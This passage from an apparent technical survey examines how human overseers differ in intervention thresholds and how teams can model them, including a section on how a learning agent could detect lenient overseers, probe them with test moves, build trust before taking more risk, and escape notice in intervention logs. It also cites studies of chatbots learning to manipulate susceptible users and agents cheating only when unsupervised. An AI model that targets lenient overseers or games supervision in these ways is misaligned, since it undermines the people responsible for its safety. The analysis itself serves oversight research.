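Testing the Blocker on held-back labels would not always reveal the problem. If A and C share one site, half the labels between 0.3 and 0.8 are blocks, so no Blocker can match more than about half of the labels in that range, and the poor result is a warning. If A and C work at separate sites, the Blocker can match nearly every label and pass the test, but its limit at a third site would depend on which of the first two sites the new images resemble.

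### Consistent overseers with contradictory majorities

A majority vote can also produce a rule that contradicts itself, even if every overseer is consistent. Suppose the team agrees to block a move if the arm is too fast and the jar is too close, but not if only one is true. The three overseers judge the same move as follows.

| | Too fast? | Too close? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
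| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each overseer applies the rule correctly. Yet a majority finds the arm too fast, a majority finds the jar too close, and a majority votes to let the move through. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, which can arise when a panel of judges reaches a verdict that depends on several findings.

Better voting rules do not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure that treats all people alike and decides every question by the same rule can turn every combination of consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments. The team could, for example, stop deciding every question by the same rule, vote only on speed and distance, and derive the decision to block from those answers, but then it would block a move that two of its three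 members would allow.

A Blocker trained on interventions alone would avoid this contradiction, since it learns only from the last column. But Saunders and colleagues suggest adding explanations of what makes an action catastrophic, so that the Blocker can learn from fewer examples. If researchers trained one classifier on the explanations and another on the interventions, the two could classify the same move differently, and the constraint would depend on which one was connected to the robot.

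The paradox disappears when overseers differ only in how much risk they accept. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting stays consistent if people can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are on one side and those who answer no are on the other. Overseers with different thresholds on one risk scale form such a line, from the strictest to the most lenient. With an odd number of them, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent. No such line exists for the overseers in the table above. B and C differ about speed and distance in opposite directions, so A must stand between them, but then the only vote for blocking has a vote against it on each side. Differences in level alone therefore blur a majority rule without making it contradictory, whereas pattern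 noise can both blur it and make it contradictory.

### Which moments count as bad

Some methods learn from the moments just before an intervention as well as from the intervention itself. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when it makes a mistake or seems about to. The robot learns by imitation from four kinds of data: human demonstrations, human takeovers, its own ordinary actions, and its own actions shortly before a takeover. Sirius gives the actions before a takeover zero weight, on the assumption that they led to the trouble. It gives takeovers half of the total weight and demonstrations a weight equal to their share of the data.

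Each step's weight is its category's target share of the data divided by that category's actual share. If a data set contains 30% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% steps before takeovers and 55% ordinary robot steps, each takeover step has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, each demonstration step has a weight of 1, and each ordinary robot step has a weight of 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36.

Liu and colleagues count the last 15 robot steps before a takeover as the run-up to it, or about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. Suppose the arm approaches the jar and the risk rises by 0.1 a second. A takes over at 0.3, so the part of the approach between 0.1 and 0.3 gets a weight of zero. For B the discarded part lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and for C between 0.6 and 0.8. The three windows do not overlap. The software therefore discards the arm's approach at risk 0.2 when A is watching,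 but keeps the same approach as normal behaviour to copy when B or C is.

Drift in a single overseer's threshold has the same effect. If B's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the window moves up with it, and the approach between 0.3 and 0.4 now counts as acceptable even though the arm behaves the same way. The window matters because Liu and colleagues found that robots did worse in simulation when the steps before a takeover were treated as ordinary ones.

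The heavy weight on takeovers pulls the pooled policy towards A. Near a risk of 0.3, steps where A steers away from the jar have a weight of 5, while steps where C's robot continues towards it have a weight of 0.36. With equal numbers of each, the policy would mostly learn to steer away. Sirius's handling of memory could strengthen this pull. When storage is full, its best-performing version starts by discarding the episodes with the fewest interventions, and on a mixed roster many of those would be C's.

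Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each task, and they acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's tolerance of risk. With more people, the corrections might also conflict. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections often differed from what the robot ended up learning, perhaps because the person and the robot solved the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. They warn that a robot that treats every correction as strictly binding may learn an undesirable mixture of strategies.

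### Correcting labels and averaging them

Even a few wrong labels can make a Blocker fail. In Road Runner, an early version by Saunders and colleagues worked at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

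This is good evidence that label quality matters, though the team did not report retraining without the corrections, so some of the improvement may have come from the new training run. It is not evidence about thresholds, because the corrected labels were mistakes, and Saunders and colleagues do not trace them to a difference in how much risk the two overseers accepted. A reviewer could check the recordings to see whether Road Runner was about to die, but when A blocks a move at risk 0.4 and C allows it, the reviewer may find no mistake to correct.

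Cleaning the labels could hide disagreement between overseers. One of the team's methods was to look for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. If a Blocker has learned the majority limit of 0.5, this search will flag A's blocks between 0.3 and 0.5 and C's approvals between 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who "corrected" them all would make 0.5 the official limit without having deliberately chosen it.

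It is tempting to think that a large enough data set makes all of this unnecessary, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For random errors this is true. With enough labels, a majority classifier will find B's threshold of 0.5 despite B's noise. Differences between people behave differently. If m overseers each judge n clips, the variance of their average threshold is

σb²/m + σw²/(m × n)

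More clips reduce only the second term. With three overseers and the earlier values of σb = 0.15 and σw = 0.05, the standard deviation of the average is 0.091 after one clip each and still 0.087 after a hundred.

Adding overseers makes the average threshold more precise. With twelve people and one clip each, its standard deviation falls to 0.046. But individual thresholds still differ as much as before, so the pooled curve stays shallow, and extra data only improve the estimate of that curve. Under strict avoidance, adding overseers makes the agent more timid, because a larger group is likely to include someone stricter. With thresholds spread around 0.5 as before and no noise, the strictest of three overseers has a threshold of 0.37 on average, the strictest of ten 0.27, and the strictest of thirty 0.19.

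Averaging also does not remove a drift that all overseers share. If every threshold rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6 during a training run, the average over the run is 0.55, no matter how many overseers and labels contribute to it.

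## How a learning agent can exploit uneven oversight

An agent that cannot tell its overseers apart must learn one level of risk for all of them. If its observations reveal who is on duty, ordinary reward maximisation will push it to learn a different level for each. Overseer C allows fast moves, which then earn their reward, but the same moves bring a penalty under overseer A. Training therefore makes fast moves more likely in scenes that resemble C's shifts and less likely in scenes that resemble A's. The agent can learn this without having a concept of an overseer or intending to evade one.

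Suppose again that riskier behaviour earns more, that A, B and C work equal shifts, and that each intervention costs the agent a penalty of 0.8. Ignoring noise, the agent does best at these levels of risk:

| On duty | Agent that cannot tell who is on duty | Agent that can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.53 |

Overseers never interrupt either agent, so the intervention logs show no difference between them. Yet the second agent earns 78% more reward by taking more risk with B and C. To notice this, researchers would have to score the risk of uninterrupted episodes and group the scores by overseer. Once the penalty is above 0.7, exceeding the threshold of an overseer the agent has identified never increases its reward, so raising the penalty further, even from 0.8 to 80, would not change the second agent's behavior.

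An agent could tell which overseer is watching from many details, such as the floor and lighting of a site, the daylight at a certain hour, or the tasks that one person usually assigns. It could also recognize overseers by how they correct it, since one may grab the controls abruptly and another may steer gently and hand back control at once.

The cue does not have to be reliable. Let p be the chance that C is on duty, with A and B equally likely otherwise, and let c be the penalty. Running at 0.8 beats running at 0.3 when

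0.8 − (1 − p) × c > 0.3, or p > 1 − 0.5/c

With a penalty of c = 0.8, p has to exceed 37.5%, and it is already 33% with no cue. A penalty of 2 raises that minimum to 75%, so heavy penalties offer some protection against weak cues. An agent that acts on a weak cue will also often be wrong, and the resulting interventions by A and B will appear in the log.

An agent with a memory can also identify the overseer by testing. It first makes a move at risk 0.5, which only A blocks. If that goes through, it tries 0.8, which B blocks and C allows. These tests reduce reward by an average of 0.47 compared with knowing the overseer from the start, but the knowledge adds 0.23 per move, so testing increases total reward in any shift of more than two moves. The log would then contain a single intervention early in each of A's and B's shifts, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary error.

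Even an overseer who rarely works can matter. If A covers 98% of shifts and C covers 2%, an agent that can't tell them apart keeps its risk at 0.3. An agent that can tell them apart raises its risk to 0.8 whenever C is on duty, but its average risk rises only from 0.30 to 0.31.

### Chatbots that treated susceptible users differently

Language models have learned to single out a minority this small. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the main test of targeting, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as a therapist for users with problems such as gambling, drug use or theft. Another language model wrote the users' profiles and messages, and a second copy of Llama rated each reply from the user's point of view.

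Some of the simulated users were "gameable". They gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and their profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users' profiles implied that they made their own decisions. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on these examples.

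Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of other users. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. These tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. An average over all shifts would similarly hide what the agent does under C.

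The profiles may have made the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that the description "gullible" may have made the original model more careful, and so slower to discover that harmful replies earned high ratings.

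In another version, gameable users and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This resembles an agent testing its overseer, and the harmful behavior toward other users shows that such tests can give the wrong answer.

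These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn during training to detect a difference between the people who give feedback, even if the cue is arbitrary. They are weaker evidence about overseers because no real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made the two groups respond differently. A user who rewards bad advice also differs from an overseer who accepts a little more risk.

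Some evidence comes from real people, though it doesn't concern differences between them. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led language models to mislead the people who rated them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce situations that defeated the filter on its actions, exploiting a weakness in a classifier trained on human labels. Automatic checks on robots carry a similar risk. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, warn that when a check misjudges whether a grasp succeeded, training can reinforce the error and the robot may repeat it.

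Hiding which overseer is on duty should make it harder for an agent to target individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who interacts with the model directly. An overseer who takes over a robot arm does this, and the takeover reveals something about them. Removing names from the data is therefore not enough if the agent can still see the site, recognise a style of correction or test the overseer.

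### Good conduct first, risk later

People tend to intervene less when they trust a robot, so an agent could also gain by behaving carefully at first and taking more risk once its overseers have relaxed. This could work even if the overseers were perfectly anonymous, provided that most of them respond in the same way.

Suppose B's threshold rises permanently from 0.5 to 0.7 after the agent has kept its risk at 0.3 for k moves. The agent gives up 0.2 per move during the careful start, then gains an extra 0.2 per move under the higher threshold. Starting carefully is therefore a net gain if the agent makes more than 2k moves in total.

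Most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below one. The careful start, which lasts k moves, is worthwhile only if γ^k is above 0.5. It can therefore last up to 68 moves with γ = 0.99, but only six with γ = 0.9. An agent that gives weight only to the next few seconds gains nothing from building trust over days of supervision.

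Learning such a strategy by trial and error is also hard, because the reward arrives long after the good conduct that made it possible. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten turns and did not see significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but their results do not show this.

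Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, built a robot that considers how likely its supervisor is to be watching. For each task, the robot chooses between the plan its supervisor expects and a more efficient plan that looks wrong to the supervisor, whose map differs from the robot's. The robot's model has four levels of trust, each with its own probability that the supervisor will monitor the robot. Using the expected plan raises trust by one level. Using the more efficient plan lowers trust if the supervisor is watching but raises it if they are not, because they then learn only that the robot reached its goal. Under most settings, the best policy was to use the expected plan at the two lowest levels of trust and the more efficient plan at the two highest.

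The researchers recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could either monitor the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. The trust-aware robot ended with an average trust score of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always used the surprising plan. The team estimated the monitoring rates from participants who had worked with other versions of the robot:

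| Trust level | Chance that the person monitors |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 (highest) | 23% |

A surprising plan would thus go unseen 28% of the time at the lowest level and 77% at the highest. On the intervention curve, this resembles a rise in λ more than a rise in τ, since someone labelling images cannot react to risk at any level. The figures depend on the set-up, which paid people to look away. The researchers also excluded participants who monitored in three rounds or fewer, so the true monitoring rates were probably lower.

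Zahedi and colleagues assumed that the robot's map was correct, so its surprising plans would be harmless. They also assumed that the robot could find out how much the supervisor trusted it, which the study measured with a questionnaire after every round. They acknowledge that a robot's map may be wrong, and suggest that its model should then include a small chance of failure, with a large penalty, when nobody is watching, so that the robot does not build more trust than it deserves. Without such a penalty, the same calculation would lead the robot to take a risky shortcut as readily as a safe one.

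An agent does not always benefit from high trust. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a simulation in which a robot scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear at each. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust in the robot. The team compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. Under "disuse", they ignore the robot and use their own judgment, and under "reverse psychology", they do the opposite of what it recommends.

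With reverse psychology, trust of 0.2 is as useful to the robot as trust of 0.8. At 0.2, the robot can recommend the wrong action, and the person will take the right one 80% of the time. The least useful level is 0.5, where the advice has no effect on average. Around that level, the best policy was to lower trust, because in this model a failure changes trust more than a success. When trust started at 0.33 and the robot had accurate sensors, average trust fell to 0.22 by the end of the mission. Under the disuse assumption, the robot had no reason to give bad advice, and trust rose to 0.48.

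An extra reward for gaining trust, largest at the first sites, reduced the manipulation. Average trust then ended at 0.35, but the mission score worsened from −768 to −833. The robot still gave reversed advice to a distrustful person at the last site, when little of the mission remained. Guo and colleagues tested no human participants, and the evidence they cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people. Their result shows that the best policy depends strongly on the assumed human response, but it does not show that real overseers would respond this way.

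In the virtual-dog study, people rewarded a step from a badly behaved dog and punished the same step from a better-behaved one. If overseers likewise judge an agent against its own record, it could gain by starting badly and improving slowly. An agent would benefit from a careful start if its overseers become more trusting, and from a poor start if they become more demanding.

### Safe interruptibility

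Another approach is to stop the agent from adapting to its overseers at all. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot and carries it inside. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it.

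An interruption temporarily replaces an agent's behaviour with another policy, such as stopping. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not affect what it eventually learns. That is, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After a move, they adjust its value towards these targets:

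Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

If A forces the arm to stop, the stop enters Sarsa's target and lowers the value of moves that lead to places where A tends to intervene. Q-learning's target uses the best next action whatever A does, so Q-learning does not learn to avoid A. Orseau and Armstrong show that, with a small change, Sarsa does not learn to avoid A either, but they leave open whether every algorithm can be made to behave this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, do not behave this way unless modified.

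The definition covers any interruption rule, so the rule can differ between A's shifts and C's, and it can react to the agent. The Q-learning proof assumes that the rule depends only on the current situation, but Orseau and Armstrong say that most of their results don't need this assumption. The formal rule describes how the agent responds once someone has pressed the stop button, while the person's decision to press it is part of the environment. The proof therefore requires the agent's description of the situation to include whatever affects that decision, such as how much the overseer has come to trust the agent. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to overseers who inspect the agent's entire policy before deciding whether to change its action.

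The guarantee applies to forced actions and assumes that the reward is already correct, so it does not solve the problem of A, B and C. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, an intervention also adds a penalty to the reward. A Q-learning agent that can recognise its overseers would learn from those penalties to run at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, like the agent in the first table.

Without the penalty, the Q-learning agent would aim for a risk of 1.0 on every shift, whoever was overseeing it, and A, B and C would each have to stop it at their own threshold. The log would then show their differences as onset risks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, but the agent would have learned no safety limit and would need supervision indefinitely.

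The guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Interruptions therefore have to fail sometimes during training, although the chance of failure can shrink towards zero. For an arm next to a glass jar, this would mean deliberately letting some dangerous moves through. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the theory to several agents, includes the same safeguard against constant interruption.

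Langlois and Everitt compared algorithms in a small artificial environment. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and a flaw in the reward meant that cheating earned one point more than doing the task properly. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy cheated in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a three-point penalty.

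Q-learning chose reality and cheated in both places, so the supervisor always caught it. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and cheated there. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, did the task properly in simulation and cheated in reality. Each algorithm's behaviour was the same across all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour preferable, even though it earned less reward, because it showed the supervisor the flaw in the reward.

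## Modelling each overseer and choosing which threshold to enforce

A team cannot choose the level of risk its agent ends up with by penalising interventions or by ignoring them. To choose it, the team needs to know the threshold behind each overseer's decisions. A statistical model of the overseers can estimate the thresholds of A, B and C, but the team has to decide separately whose threshold the agent should respect.

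### A threshold for each overseer

Averaging the risk scores at which an overseer stepped in gives a poor estimate of their threshold if they have rarely intervened. A new overseer who has stepped in once, at a score of 0.8, may be as lenient as C, but they may also have misjudged that moment, or the score may have been wrong.

A hierarchical model deals with this by treating the overseers as members of a population. It has two levels:

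τ(i) ~ Normal(μ, σb²)

P(overseer i steps in at risk r) = (1 − λ)Φ((r − τ(i))/σw)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". As before, μ is the population mean and σb the between-overseer spread. Each overseer follows the usual curve with their own threshold. Because the software fits both levels together, the population estimates help estimate the threshold of an overseer with little data.

If risk rises gradually and overseers step in as it crosses their threshold, the estimate is a weighted average:

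estimate = μ + w × (average onset risk − μ)

w = σb² / (σb² + (σw² + σe²)/n)

Here n is the number of interventions and σe is the typical error of the risk score. Suppose the population mean is 0.5, the spread 0.15, the noise 0.05 and the score's error 0.15. For an overseer whose interventions average 0.8, the model gives these results:

| Interventions | Weight w | Estimated threshold | Standard deviation of the estimate |
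|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

Statisticians call this pull towards the population mean "shrinkage". It reduces the average error across overseers, but it can make estimates for unusual overseers less accurate until there is more data on them. After one intervention at 0.3, the model would estimate A's threshold at 0.41, so a team relying on that estimate would allow more risk than A does.

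Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the risk score. With a perfect score, a single intervention at 0.8 would give an estimate of 0.77, the same as nine interventions with the imperfect one. Improving the score may therefore take less effort than collecting more decisions.

More interventions help only if the score's errors are independent, because otherwise they don't cancel out. If a badly placed camera shifts every score at one site by the same unknown amount, typically 0.15, the estimate after nine interventions is 0.65 instead of 0.77.

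Moves that an overseer allows are also evidence about their threshold. Suppose a new overseer has never intervened but has let a move at risk 0.6 go through. If the score is accurate and they were watching, their threshold must be above 0.6, and the model's estimate of it rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If there is a 10% chance that they were looking away, the estimate rises only to 0.63.

With the thresholds in hand, a team can work out how much danger each decision implies. Suppose the score puts a move at 0.5, with an error of 0.15. Ignoring the overseers' own noise, their decisions change the estimated risk as follows:

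| | Overseer blocks the move | Overseer allows the move |
|---|---|---|
| A (τ = 0.3) | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| B (τ = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| C (τ = 0.8) | 0.86 | 0.49 |

A blocks most moves in this range, so a block by A adds little evidence of danger, while a block by C is strong evidence. Under a limit of 0.4, the team would label the move safe if A or B had allowed it, but not if C had. A team with a risk score still needs overseers because the score is rough and people notice things it misses.

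### Thresholds that move

The model so far gives each overseer one threshold for good. The simplest way to add drift is to let the threshold take a random step before each session:

τ(i, t) = τ(i, t − 1) + step

Suppose C has intervened 100 times at an average risk of 0.8, then intervenes nine times in a new session at an average of 0.6. If the model assumes C's threshold is fixed, the estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, because the old data outweigh the new. If it assumes the threshold shifts by about 0.05 between sessions, the estimate falls to 0.70. If the assumed shift is large, ordinary noise will move the estimate as if C's standard had changed.

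A threshold that rises through a tiring shift may return to normal the next day, which a random walk does not capture. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, use a model in which each person's threshold keeps moving back towards its own mean:

τ(t) = m + a × (τ(t − 1) − m) + random change

With a = 0, the threshold is drawn independently around the mean m on every trial. The closer a is to 1, the longer a strict or lenient spell lasts. Vloeberghs and colleagues estimate m, a and the size of the random changes for each person, assuming that each person's values come from a shared population distribution.

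They also simulated what happens when researchers wrongly assume a fixed threshold, and found that the simulated people seemed worse at telling the stimuli apart than they were. Likewise, if B's noise is 0.1 and B's threshold varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, a fixed-threshold model would estimate B's noise at about 0.14. A manager might then send B for unnecessary training in spotting danger.

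The simulated people also seemed to repeat their previous answers, although the simulation did not include this tendency. An overseer would likewise intervene several times in a row during a strict period, and someone fitting a fixed-threshold model could wrongly conclude that each intervention makes the next more likely.

In simulations with 50 people and 500 trials each, the estimated path of the threshold correlated with the true path at 0.84 on average, with individual correlations ranging from 0.59 to 0.96. Adding people improved the population estimates more than adding trials did. But 500 decisions by an overseer may hold much less information than 500 trials of a perception experiment, where both answers are common. An overseer who intervenes 5% of the time would intervene only 25 times in 500 decisions.

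Vloeberghs and colleagues then fitted the model to real data from 20 people, who each completed 2,790 trials of a perception task. The values of a ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, which means that half of any departure from the mean disappeared within about 3 to 17 trials. These departures are much shorter than an overseer's work shift, so a model of overseers may need a fast component for them and a slow one for drift.

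Essay markers also become stricter or more lenient as they work through a pile. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) introduces a model that links a marker's severity in each period to their severity in the period before. Earlier models treated the periods as unrelated, so they needed more data to follow a gradual change.

A random step only describes drift. A model of trust can also try to predict it from the agent's record. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, treat trust as a hidden state that changes with the performance of the system:

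next trust = a × trust + b × recent performance + constant

a and b can differ between good and bad spells, so trust may fall faster than it rises. A second equation links trust to what the supervisor does. An overseer's threshold τ could depend on the trust state, and the model would then predict a higher τ after a run of successes.

The 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. They could widen or narrow the robots' formation, which made the search faster or more reliable, and they reported every change in their trust. The researchers fitted the model to one session and used it to predict trust in the next. They compared a separate model for each person, one model for everyone, and one for each of three clusters of similar people.

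The single shared model had the largest worst-case error. The models for two of the clusters had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models, which the researchers attributed to the individual models overfitting, apparently because one session provided too little data. This supports using data from similar people to inform each person's model, as a hierarchical model does. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because one of the two clusters contained only about four people, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51.

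The results also raise doubts about the model. In a cluster with about a third of the participants, the fitted b was negative, so the model predicted less trust as performance improved. The participants were also adjusting a search pattern rather than guarding against accidents, so the study does not show that trust would predict a safety threshold.

### What the records must contain

These models work only if the records can be used to separate differences between overseers from differences between situations. This requires the software to store who made each decision, as a noise audit does. If it stores only when each shift began and ended, a model can estimate a threshold for each shift but cannot show whether a gap of 0.2 between two shifts reflects two people or one person on two days.

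Recording which overseer made each decision is not enough to compare their thresholds if they never face comparable situations. Suppose A works only in the laboratory and steps in at an average risk score of 0.3, while C works only in the warehouse and steps in at 0.8. C may be more lenient by 0.5, or the warehouse cameras may raise every risk score by 0.5, in which case A and C have the same threshold. The curve depends only on the difference r − τ, so adding the same amount to a site's risks and to its overseer's threshold changes none of the predictions. More data from the same rota therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

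An overseer who works at both sites makes it possible to compare their scores. If B steps in at 0.5 in the laboratory and 0.7 in the warehouse, the warehouse scores may be 0.2 too high, which would put C's true threshold at 0.6. This assumes that B applies the same standard in both places. Having several people work at both sites would make that assumption safer, and having everyone judge the same anchor clips would be better still.

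The risk score must also be independent of the overseers. A Blocker's output rates every move between 0 and 1, but it is unsuitable as the score because the Blocker is trained on the overseers' decisions. Suppose every overseer's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on an independent scale, and the team retrains the Blocker on their latest decisions. Its output for a move that half of them block is still 0.5, so their average onset score stays the same even though they have all become more lenient.

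Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of when people intervene has a similar weakness for comparing overseers. It calculates the advantage of the human's action from the policy in training, which learns from the same interventions. The scale of the advantage also varies between tasks, so they set the effort term c by hand, at 60 for opening a drawer and 150 for pressing a button in simulation. They chose values that kept interventions below 30% of the time, so the difference between the values doesn't measure how much risk anyone accepts.

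The model could be extended by fitting a separate c for each person and treating these values as draws from a shared population. But in the study with a real arm, each of the ten participants' corrections trained a separate copy of the policy, so the same c could mean different things for different people. A fairer comparison would need one fixed measure for everyone. The model also assumes that people know what the robot is about to do. If an overseer wrongly expects the arm to swerve, they will wait longer, and the model will treat the delay as reluctance to take over.

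Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimate of how close the robot was to success as a fixed measure, which did not depend on when people intervened. In their model, a person intervenes with one probability if this estimate has risen by less than δ over the last k steps, and with another if it has risen by more. The value of δ could vary from person to person, just as τ can.

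δ measures impatience, and leaving it out of the model makes an impatient overseer look more cautious than they are. Suppose an overseer has a safety threshold of 0.5 but also takes over whenever the arm gets stuck, which usually happens at a risk of about 0.1. If each cause accounts for half of the interventions, the average onset risk is 0.3, and this overseer looks the same as A. The records therefore need to include the reason for each intervention, or a measure of progress from which the model can infer it.

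### One true label or several standards

Researchers who combine labels from several people often use a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has one unobserved true label and that each annotator has their own error rates. An overseer's error rates would be the share of safe actions they block and the share of dangerous actions they allow. The algorithm estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate everyone's error rates, uses those rates to improve the label estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

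Suppose overseers A, B and C label the same moves, whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ignoring noise, they block moves with risks above 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The model estimates that B makes no errors. A blocks 40% of the moves that B allows, so the model gives A a false-alarm rate of 40%. C allows 60% of the moves that B blocks, so the model estimates that C misses 60% of dangerous moves.

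This account reproduces the frequency of every combination of labels exactly, so no test of fit would reveal that it treats B's tolerance for risk as correct and the other two people's as mistaken. The error rates also depend on how risky the agent's actions are. If the agent improves until its risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.35, A's false-alarm rate drops from 40% to 14%, even though A has not changed.

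Exam boards use a different kind of model, the many-facet Rasch model, which has a parameter for how severe each marker is. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* sets out its standard form. If the only possible marks are pass and fail, it reduces to

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7(ability − difficulty of the task − severity of the marker)))

The constant 1.7 makes this curve almost the same as Φ. If we replace ability with risk, a pass with a block, and severity with the threshold, the formula is close to the overseer curve used throughout. A severe examiner passes fewer essays just as overseer C blocks fewer moves, so severity in an examiner corresponds to leniency in an overseer. The difficulty term can represent kinds of situation that all overseers are less likely to block.

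The formula has the same ambiguity as the two sites. Adding 0.1 to every ability and every severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the modeller has to fix the scale, for instance by requiring the task difficulties to add up to zero and assuming a distribution for the abilities. For overseers, an independent risk score fixes the scale and gives the thresholds a meaning outside the model.

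The standard model gives every marker an equally steep curve, so it would need an extra parameter for overseers who differ in sensitivity. An existing version allows for markers who use the steps of a rating scale differently. Applied to overseers, it could describe one person who moves quickly from slowing the arm to stopping it, and another who slows it early but almost never stops it.

Examiners usually estimate a marker's severity in order to correct for it, because a student shouldn't fail for having drawn a strict marker. The Rasch model keeps each person's standard as a separate number and leaves the pass mark open. Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes that each case has one true label, is more suitable when a fact could settle the disagreement, as with the mistaken labels in Road Runner. No fact settles whether a risk of 0.4 is acceptable, so using that model there would impose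 a threshold that nobody had deliberately chosen.

### Evidence from agents and robots

So far, the evidence that modelling people separately helps in agent training is indirect, and even a basic record of how operators differ is rare. *I3L* (2026) provides one for three people with different levels of experience, who corrected a robot arm as it learned to hang mugs. Each supervised 25 episodes in each of three rounds. The human's cumulative share of the work fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third.

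At first, one operator seems to have intervened twice as much as the others. These shares are cumulative, but if the rounds were about equally long, that operator's share in the last two rounds averaged about 13%, compared with roughly 10% and 14% for the others. Someone who had fitted a personal model to the first round alone would have mistaken the early gap for a lasting trait, an error that shrinkage is meant to limit. The shares measure how much each operator intervened, which depends on skill and on the robot's mistakes as well as on thresholds.

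Huq and colleagues tested whether a model tailored to a style of supervision predicts interventions better. They took a language model already trained on the web-agent users' data and further trained one copy for each of the Hands-on, Collaborative and Takeover styles. They scored the copies on timing and deducted points for every false alarm before the real intervention. Each copy predicted its own group better than the other copies did, except that the Hands-on copy predicted the Takeover users better than the Takeover copy did.

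A hierarchical model would predict this. The Takeover group's 11 interventions are too few to support a separate model, so the group does better by borrowing from others. A hierarchical model would make this adjustment gradually, whereas these researchers had to choose between one copy and another.

The predictions were weak overall, though. The best general model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention. It did better on timing, scoring 0.303 out of 1, but Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model not trained on these data, scored 0.293. The test set contained only about 37 interventions across all styles, so the differences between the copies could easily be due to chance.

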